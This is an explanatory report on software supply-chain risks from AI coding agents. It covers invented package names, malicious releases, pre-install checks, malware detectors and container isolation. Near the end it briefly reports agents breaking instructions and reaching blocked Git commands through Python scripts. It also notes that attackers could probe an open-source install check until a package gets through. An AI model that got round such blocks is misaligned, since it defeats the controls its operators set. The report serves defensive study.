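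Codex and Claude Code often favour different tools. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents the same 60 open-ended requests in five projects. Their most frequent choice matched in 7 of 12 categories, but in six of those it was to write custom code instead of using an existing tool. In the seventh, log collection, it was Grafana. Claude Code recommended Bun for running JavaScript 63% of the time, and Codex 13%. Each agent's answers also varied, and the top choice in a category often accounted for less than half of them.

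Custom code has mixed effects on security. A project can't receive a malicious release through a package it doesn't use. But custom code has no other users who might find an accidental vulnerability, and if a model writes the same flawed code for thousands of projects, there is no registry through which to warn them all.

When agents do use packages, they may concentrate on the best-known ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) warns that models can overlook newer libraries that would be safer or better suited to the task. If agents concentrate on popular packages, malicious releases could be found sooner but harm more users before then.

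### Package names that models invent

Sometimes several models recommend the same nonexistent package. The install normally fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, it succeeds and brings in the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeats an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues ran on 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In the original experiment, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Spracklen's team also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those reruns, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never appeared again.

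Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the commercial models of 2024. Churilov had originally reported higher rates, partly from counting as invented some names, such as "sklearn", that are correct in Python code but differ from the package's name on the registry. Checking every name against the live registries in November lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

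The overlap between two models' inventions is:

**overlap = names that both models invented ÷ names that either model invented**

The overlap between two models' invented package names averaged 22%, and reached 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which shared 344 of 1,005 names. Models guessing independently would rarely invent the same name, because so many names are plausible. Answering the same questions must have raised the overlap, but real users ask similar questions too.

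All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same public tutorials. If so, one company retraining its model would not remove the shared errors from the others.

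The registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these names. Within six months, real packages had appeared under about 1% of the invented names. Researchers may have registered some of these to protect the names, but at least one package carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

### A made-up package that agents tried to install

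Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found an invented package name, react-codeshift, in actual use. A model had apparently blended the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for agents that somebody added to a GitHub project in October 2025. By January 2026, copies of the instructions, including a Japanese translation, had spread to 237 projects.

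Eriksen registered the name as an empty package before an attacker could. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and scanners fetch everything. Downloads of an unused package usually then drop to zero, but this one had 12 more over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, though the download counts would look the same if people had copied the command.

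The numbers are tiny, and none of the 237 projects was a major one, but the error had been spreading through copying for about three months. Eriksen found it by searching npm and GitHub for packages that did not exist, not through a user's complaint.

Agents may invent fewer package names than models that answer from memory, because they can read a project's files and check a registry. Bagmar and Saraf gave seven models a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, but whose setup instructions didn't name it. All seven worked out the right name in every run. But Celery is an easy case, because its name in the code is the same as its name on PyPI.

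### What maintainers stop hearing

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* models what happens to open source when agents come between users and maintainers. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and letting AI build it. The model covers maintainers' rewards, not security, but maintainers get both those rewards and bug reports through contact with users.

In the model, a developer first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will be. The developer then decides whether to share it, which has a further cost for things like documentation and upkeep. Sharing is worthwhile only if enough users bring a reward, such as reputation, job offers or paid work. The long-run version assumes that only people who use the package directly bring any reward:

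**reward per user = original reward × (1 − v)**

Here *v* is the share of use that goes through AI. AI also makes new software cheaper to build, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The economists calculate that if *v* is 70%, development costs fall by about 12% and the reward falls by 70%. Developers would keep building as many packages as before only if the reward fell by no more than about 11%.

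With the paper's preferred values, its formulas give these long-run results at 70% AI use:

| Outcome | Change from a world without vibe coding |
|---|---:|
| Number of shared packages | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | −5% |
| Overall benefit to users | −36% |

The size of the collapse depends heavily on how maintainers are assumed to be rewarded. If AI companies paid maintainers for each use, or if most funding came from grants and company sponsors, much less would change. In the model, though, this would require at least 84% of maintainers' income to be independent of how people use the package, or AI users to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users.

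The model also holds the cost of sharing fixed, although agents can now write documentation and do much of the upkeep. The number of shared packages in the model depends on the reward divided by that cost, so if agents also cut the cost by 70%, the number would not fall. The economists took another key value from a study of video games because nobody had estimated it for open source, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

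The model also treats packages as differing only in quality, an omission that matters more for security. The paper acknowledges that some packages are infrastructure, with many dependents but little visibility. Even before agents, users of a transitive dependency rarely had any contact with its maintainer, so there is less contact for agents to reduce.

### What the data say about lost contact

The economists cite some evidence that contact is falling. The creator of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling websites, reported that visits to its documentation had dropped by about 40% since early 2023, even though Tailwind had more users than ever. Another study found that access to ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, by about 25% within six months.

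Neither figure counts bug reports. A developer who asks an AI how to centre a heading no longer needs the documentation, but may still report it when Tailwind breaks. Stack Overflow is mainly for questions about how to use software, and people would normally report a malicious release to the maintainer or the registry. A better test would compare reports per million downloads before and after agents became common, especially for packages that agents often choose.

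The number of security reports might have risen while their quality fell. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the reports the project received in 2025 were worthless and AI-generated. Volunteers spent hours investigating vulnerabilities that did not exist, time they could have spent on genuine reports.

### Whether agents could do the reporting

Agents could also report malicious releases. If five systems each had an independent 63% chance of reporting one, the chance of at least one report would be 99.3%, the same as for the 5,000 people. A 63% reporting rate is demanding but may be achievable for some attacks, since Sonnet identified a malicious package when Bagmar and Saraf asked for a review afterwards. The harness would also have to send the finding to the registry, because a warning in a session log reaches one person at most.

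Registries would need to sort reports on that scale. If agents ran 10 million installs a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, registries would get 1,000 false reports daily, more than the number of new projects added to PyPI each day. Copies of one model would probably raise the same false alarms, so staff could check each package once. But a registry should not treat 1,000 matching reports from one model as independent evidence, or a single shared mistake could lead it to remove a harmless package.

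Another advantage is that a company can change how every updated copy behaves by correcting its model or harness, whereas nobody could retrain 5,000 developers as quickly. Bagmar and Saraf's prompt about vulnerable versions is the kind of change that a company could ship to all its users.

But someone has to discover the blind spot first, and progress on invented package names has been mixed. DeepSeek's rate of 4.8% in 2026 is far below the 2024 average for open models, though that average included many small ones. Commercial models barely improved, even though Spracklen and colleagues had publicised the problem. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* cites evidence that model updates can also change which libraries an agent prefers.

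The findings support the crowd view's main premise, because thousands of copies of a few agents are much less varied than their number would lead one to expect. Nobody has measured whether malicious releases now go unreported for longer. The crowd view is strongest for attacks that scanners miss, where losing even a small chance that a user will report the attack could matter a great deal.

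## Which checks machines can take over, and what stays with people

Before installing a package, a careful person would want to know six things:

- whether it is the package they meant to install
- whether it comes from a source they trust
- whether that version has a known vulnerability
- whether the code is harmful
- what the code could do if it is harmful
- who answers for the decision to use it

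Few people checked all of these, but a program can check some of them on every install. Programs reliably compare names, addresses and version numbers with a list. They are less reliable at recognising harmful code, and they cannot take responsibility for a choice.

### A check that runs before the install

After testing the agents, Bagmar and Saraf wrote a pre-install check for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python long. The harness passes each shell command to the check before running it. The check ignores everything except Python installs with pip or uv. When it finds one, it takes these steps:

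1. It picks out the packages, versions, registry addresses and dependency lists that the command names.
2. It looks for a setting that would make the installer read a different configuration file, which could redirect the install without showing an address.
3. It compares each registry address with a list of three trusted ones, all run by PyPI.
4. It opens any dependency list named in the command and looks for other registry addresses inside.
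5. It compares each package name with those of popular packages, and flags a name that is one character off, has two neighbouring characters swapped or differs only in its punctuation.
6. It asks PyPI whether the package exists, and flags any package that first appeared less than 30 days ago.
7. It looks up each exact version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. It gives a warning only if a corrected version exists, and names the lowest one.

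A single warning blocks the command. The agent gets the list of reasons and can then correct the command or ask the user.

The check caught 10 of the 11 traps that Bagmar and Saraf tried it on. It missed the error message that recommended an unneeded package, because that package exists on PyPI and nothing about its name, source or version was wrong. Every agent had caught that trap without help. The check also stopped the vulnerable versions that no agent had refused. With the check added, any of the nine pairings of harness and model would therefore have caught all 11 traps.

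Bagmar and Saraf designed the check around the same traps, so the result shows that it works as intended, not how it would do against new attacks. The check reads only the install command, so it doesn't cover tools that install whatever a project's files list without naming a package in the command. It also ignores transitive dependencies. The average npm package brings in 79 others, so a check of this design would examine only one package in 80. Bagmar and Saraf say that a production version should examine every package the installer has selected.

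Covering more packages would raise more false alarms. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI (0.5%), including tomli, which is one letter away from toml. If that rate applied independently to every package in an install of *n* packages, then:

**chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.995ⁿ**

The estimated chance of at least one alarm is about 5% when installing 10 packages and 33% when installing 80. The same few packages would cause most of the alarms, so a person could approve a package such as tomli once and not be asked about it again. But the estimate is based on popular packages and leaves out the vulnerability lookup. The 30-day rule flags every new package, and most new packages are harmless.

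### Whether it is the intended package

The developer who typed a package's name used to be the only check on it, and Tschacher's experiment showed how often that check failed. Software can now compare the name with a list of popular packages, which catches most lookalikes of those packages. The comparison misses lookalikes of packages too obscure to be on the list, and wrong packages whose names don't resemble any on it. Software can detect that two names are similar, but it can't determine which package the user needs.

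An allowlist avoids the problem by refusing every package that nobody has approved, including any whose name a model invented. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, recommends limiting agents to vetted packages and asking a person about new ones. However, somebody has to maintain the list, and an agent cannot use a better package that nobody has considered yet.

For a project that is already set up, a lockfile does much the same job. An agent that installs exactly what the lockfile records has no names or versions to choose. Nesbitt argues that agents should never regenerate a lockfile unless asked, and that when they need a new package, they should show the proposed lockfile change before installing anything. Lockfiles can also hold a fingerprint of each package's files, so that the install fails if the files have changed. According to *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026),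 pnpm now rejects entries that have no fingerprint. However, if the wrong package gets into a lockfile, every later install from it will fetch that package.

When an agent tries to install a package that does not exist, it has probably invented the name. Nesbitt suggests that registries and harnesses record these failed requests. The registry could then protect those names before an attacker registers them.

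### Whether the source is trusted

A developer might have noticed an unfamiliar registry address in a setup guide, but most of the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested did not object to one. This is one of the easiest checks to automate, because a program only has to compare the address with a short list of trusted ones. The outline that Bagmar and Saraf published accepts any address that contains a trusted one. An address can contain a trusted name without belonging to that name's owner, so a production version should compare the whole host name.

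The list also has to suit its users. Many companies run private registries for their own code, and a list containing only PyPI would block their ordinary installs until somebody added the private registry's address.

npm now restricts some sources by default. Version 12 refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or a web address instead of a registry, unless the installer allows them, as GitHub (2026) explained before the release. The rule covers transitive dependencies too. One reason for it was that a Git dependency could run code during an install even when the user had turned install scripts off. A project that names the wrong registry is a separate problem, and pnpm has dealt with part of it. Its recent versions stop a project's files from sending the user's login credentials to a different registry.

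### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation, a signed record of a package's source and build, gives stronger evidence of origin than an address does. An installer that required one would have refused the malicious version of axios, which had none. Nesbitt says attestations will not stop every attack, but he recommends that harnesses require them by default.

The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites, shows why. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the packages normally has 12.7 million downloads a week. According to traeai's *Postmortem*, which summarizes TanStack's own account, the attacker got code to run inside TanStack's automated release process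 and took temporary publishing credentials from its memory, without stealing any npm tokens. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, confirms that the attack reached its systems the same day. Outside investigators found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

All 84 versions had valid attestations, according to the security site Patch Day Alert and CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. Patch Day Alert explains that the attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, main branch and usual release process. The builds had run there, but so had the attacker's code. An attestation records where a package was built and does not show whether the code inside is safe.

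CybelAngel calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. In August, Socket found ten malicious versions of a code generation tool, all with valid attestations (*OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case in September.

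Requiring attestations is still worthwhile, because an attacker then has to get inside the build process rather than just steal a password. The agents in Shan's experiment never verified an attestation, so a program would have to do it for them. But an installer that treated a valid attestation as proof of safety would have accepted every malicious TanStack release.

### Whether the version has a known vulnerability

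Somebody used to have to follow security news or run an audit to find out about a known vulnerability. A program is well suited to this check, which only requires a database lookup, but the agents did worst on it. Package managers are making the lookup easier, and Nesbitt counted five tools that added or expanded an audit command between May and September 2026. Audits such as npm's still run only after the install, so somebody has to read the result.

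The lookup misses unreported vulnerabilities. Bagmar and Saraf's check also omits flaws that have no corrected version, because upgrading would not help. This reduces the number of warnings, but a developer who knew about a serious unfixed flaw might choose a different package.

Lockfiles make this problem slightly worse because they keep a vulnerable version in place until somebody updates it. Nesbitt points out that a package an agent added for a one-off task may still be in the project six months later. Human developers sometimes hear about a compromised package from colleagues, he writes, but agents "don't have a grapevine." An update bot can provide that warning if somebody sets it up.

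If versions are left open, the installer may receive a malicious release minutes after it appears. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects that contain settings for coding agents. Of these, 1,063 used MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra tools. In 260 of those (24.5%), the settings named a server's package without fixing its version. The agent's own tools can therefore change from one day to the next, even if a lockfile fixes the versions of the packages used by the project it is working on.

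### Whether the code is harmful

Hardly anyone read a package's code before installing it, so a machine that reads it mostly adds a check instead of replacing one. But malicious releases are rare, so even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can raise more false alarms than true ones.

In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues tested a detector for malicious packages on real uploads to PyPI. The team came from the software company SAP, the research school EURECOM and the security company Endor Labs. Their detector scores each package based on counts of features such as disguised text and calls to sensitive functions. Whoever runs it decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Over 37 days in spring 2025, PyPI received 91,949 releases, of which 216 were malicious, or about one in 426.

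| Share of harmless releases allowed to raise an alarm | Malicious releases found, of 216 | False alarms per day | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2.2 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 | 2% |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 743 | 0.8% |

Montaruli and colleagues recommend the 0.1% setting for PyPI. It found about 2.5 malicious releases a day and raised about two false alarms, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases. The true share missed may be higher, because the 216 include only those that somebody eventually found.

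The researchers chose the detector's setting to suit the staff's time. PyPI's maintainers had told other researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts, at roughly a minute each. PyPI had begun scanning uploads in 2020 but gave up two years later because of false alarms. At the 1% setting, reading all the alarms would take about three hours a week instead of half an hour, and the detector would find nearly twice as many malicious releases. That setting looks worthwhile for a registry that can pay someone for those hours.

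A company can handle the extra false alarms from a more sensitive setting because it watches fewer packages. Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector on the 584 packages that a large software company used, which had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, it raised 46 false alarms, or a little over one a day. Nobody attacked any of those packages during the trial, so it couldn't show whether the more sensitive setting catches more attacks.

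Attackers can also rewrite their code to fool a detector. In one laboratory test, a detector found 95% of ordinary malicious packages but only 24% of disguised ones. Training it on disguised examples raised its detection rate for disguised packages to 87%. Real uploads were harder than the laboratory collection. When the researchers first tried the detector on PyPI, with the false alarm rate held at 1%, it found 69% of the malicious packages.

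That drop is a reason for caution about the strong results in *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026), which describes a system that uses language models to investigate packages. A supervising model plans the investigation and gives tasks to two others, one that decodes disguised code and one that looks up suspicious web addresses. Toda and Mori tested the system on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages. On the first run, it identified 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight. It raised two false alarms, both because it classified insecure code as malicious. After up to three attempts, it had identified all 500.

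If CHASE's first-run rates held for the 91,949 PyPI releases, it would find about 213 of the 216 malicious ones and raise about 74 false alarms, slightly fewer false alarms than Montaruli and colleagues' detector at its PyPI setting. It would also be fast enough to keep up with new uploads. One server handled ten packages at a time, at an average of under 30 seconds each, so a day's uploads would take at most 21 hours.

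The malicious packages in the test came from a public collection, so somebody had already detected every one. This made the test easier than checking new packages, because CHASE can search the web and consult a database of known malicious addresses, which would help much less with a package published ten minutes ago. CHASE also reads only the files that run during installation or when a program first loads the package, plus any files that these load directly. Of the 92 malicious releases that Montaruli and colleagues' detector found on PyPI, 38 had their harmful code in other files, some of which CHASE would not have opened.

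Registries and package managers have started using this kind of inspection. Nesbitt reports that npm has scanned packages at publication since July 2026, and that the PHP package manager Composer now blocks known malware by default. A scan at publication could close the gap between detection and removal that let the axios attack go ahead.

### What harmful code can do

Once a malicious package was on a developer's computer, little prevented it from stealing the developer's passwords. npm 12 blocks install scripts, which removes the route attackers have used most. According to Socket, almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation.

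GitHub explains that the block on install scripts also covers packages that contain no such script but would make npm compile a component automatically. Robert says that a project's own scripts still run, and that npm had run dependencies' scripts by default for sixteen years.

If install scripts are blocked, attackers can move the harmful code to a file that runs when a program loads the package. They may already be doing this on PyPI. Montaruli and colleagues found the harmful code in the installation file in 35 of 92 malicious releases (38%), compared with 69% in an earlier study that they cite. Because coding agents usually test a package immediately, blocking the install script may delay such an attack by only a few seconds.

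An isolated environment limits the damage whenever the code runs. This is usually a container, which gives programs their own set of files and restricts what they can reach on the computer and the network. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) describe a system that puts the whole agent in a container. They treat the model, everything it reads and all the code it writes as untrusted, and keep the developer's personal files and passwords outside it.

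The agent needs a key to use the AI company's model, so that key is hard to keep out of the container, where malware could steal it, as the LiteLLM malware tried to do. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key must stay hidden even from the program that uses it. Nesbitt recommends cutting off the network once the packages are downloaded and giving the agent only temporary credentials for the task. A malicious package could then spoil one task but steal little of value.

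Isolation has two weaknesses that better containers will not fix. The agent's work eventually leaves the container, and if a colleague accepts a change that includes a malicious package, that package may run on the company's servers with real credentials. Isolation also makes an accidental discovery like the one at FutureSearch less likely, so somebody has to collect records of what happened inside the container.

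### Why a fixed check differs from a careful model

It would be simpler to tell the agent to be careful, but a model may not do as it is told. Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents sometimes obey an instruction, sometimes break it and often apologise afterwards. They add that no current training method can guarantee obedience. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the most specific prompt about untrusted registries worked in 14 of 15 runs. If 20 developers' agents met the same trap and each had that chance of catching it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would install the package is:

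**1 − (14/15)²⁰ ≈ 75%**

A fixed check gives the same result for all 20. If it covers the attack, it blocks the package for everyone, however the agent interprets its instructions. It can also use facts that a model may lack, such as the date a package first appeared.

This consistency also means that an attack the check does not cover exposes all 20. Attackers can find such an attack in advance, because Bagmar and Saraf's check is open source and anyone can test packages against it until one gets through. A model is harder to predict and can detect something that nobody wrote a rule for, as all the agents did with the error message, so fixed checks and models work better together than either does alone.

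Where a check runs also matters. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that agents find ways around lists of forbidden commands, citing reports of agents that were blocked from using Git directly and reached it through a Python script. Such an agent may only be trying to finish its task. Unlike a check that reads commands, a check in the package manager applies to every install that uses that package manager. A company can go further by running its own registry of approved packages and blocking network access to all others, so that the agent can't get around the rule by rewording a command.

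Another option is to have a second model watch the first. Vyskočil and colleagues object that an attacker who can trick one model may be able to trick both. That is a fair reason not to rely on a second model alone, but Anthropic's classifier still blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

### Who answers for the choice

These checks depend on people to decide which registries to trust, how new is too new, and whether to miss more attacks or put up with more false alarms. The PyPI detector uses the same program at its 0.1% and 1% settings, and the choice between them depends on how much a registry values its staff's time.

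Someone other than the agent that requests an exception should also decide whether to allow it. GitHub advises projects to save npm 12's list of approved scripts with their code, which lets a colleague see a new approval in a pull request. A rule set for the whole computer or company is harder for an agent to change than one in a project it is editing.

Kapner and colleagues found that 409 of the 2,660 projects (15.4%) set these rules loosely, either leaving a tool's version open or approving a wide range of commands in advance. Some of these approvals may be sensible, for example if the agent runs in a container with nothing to steal. The researchers looked only at settings files and did not measure whether anyone was harmed. They also searched mainly for projects that advertise their agent tools, so the share elsewhere could differ.

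People would do better to review new dependencies than to review every command an agent runs. If 1.3% of agents' pull requests add a new dependency, a team whose agents open 1,000 pull requests would have about 13 to review, few enough to give each some thought. A program could check the spelling of the package's name and look for vulnerabilities, while the reviewer considers whether the project needs the package and whether its maintainers are likely to look after it. Nesbitt also recommends keeping a record of which agent installed each package, when, and for what task. Without one, a company that learns of a malicious release may struggle to find out where it was installed.

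European Union law places responsibility on the company that sells the product. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and connected devices on the EU market, and most of it applies from December 2027. It requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including open source ones, do not make their products insecure. The Act's preamble suggests checking whether a component receives regular security updates and whether a public database lists vulnerabilities in it, both of which a program can do.

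The duty does not depend on who picked the component, so a company cannot pass it on to a coding agent. It also does not fall on volunteers who publish code without any commercial activity. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to the component's maintainers. These reports could restore some of the contact with maintainers that agents take away, at least for accidental flaws.

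Most of this supports the scanner view. A program can check names, sources and known vulnerabilities on every install, which people never did, and it works equally well whether a person or an agent is installing. The pause view still has some support at present, because none of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested had such a check built in. The crowd view is strongest for harmful code. At the setting meant for PyPI, the detector missed more than half of the malicious releases, and somebody still has to notice those.
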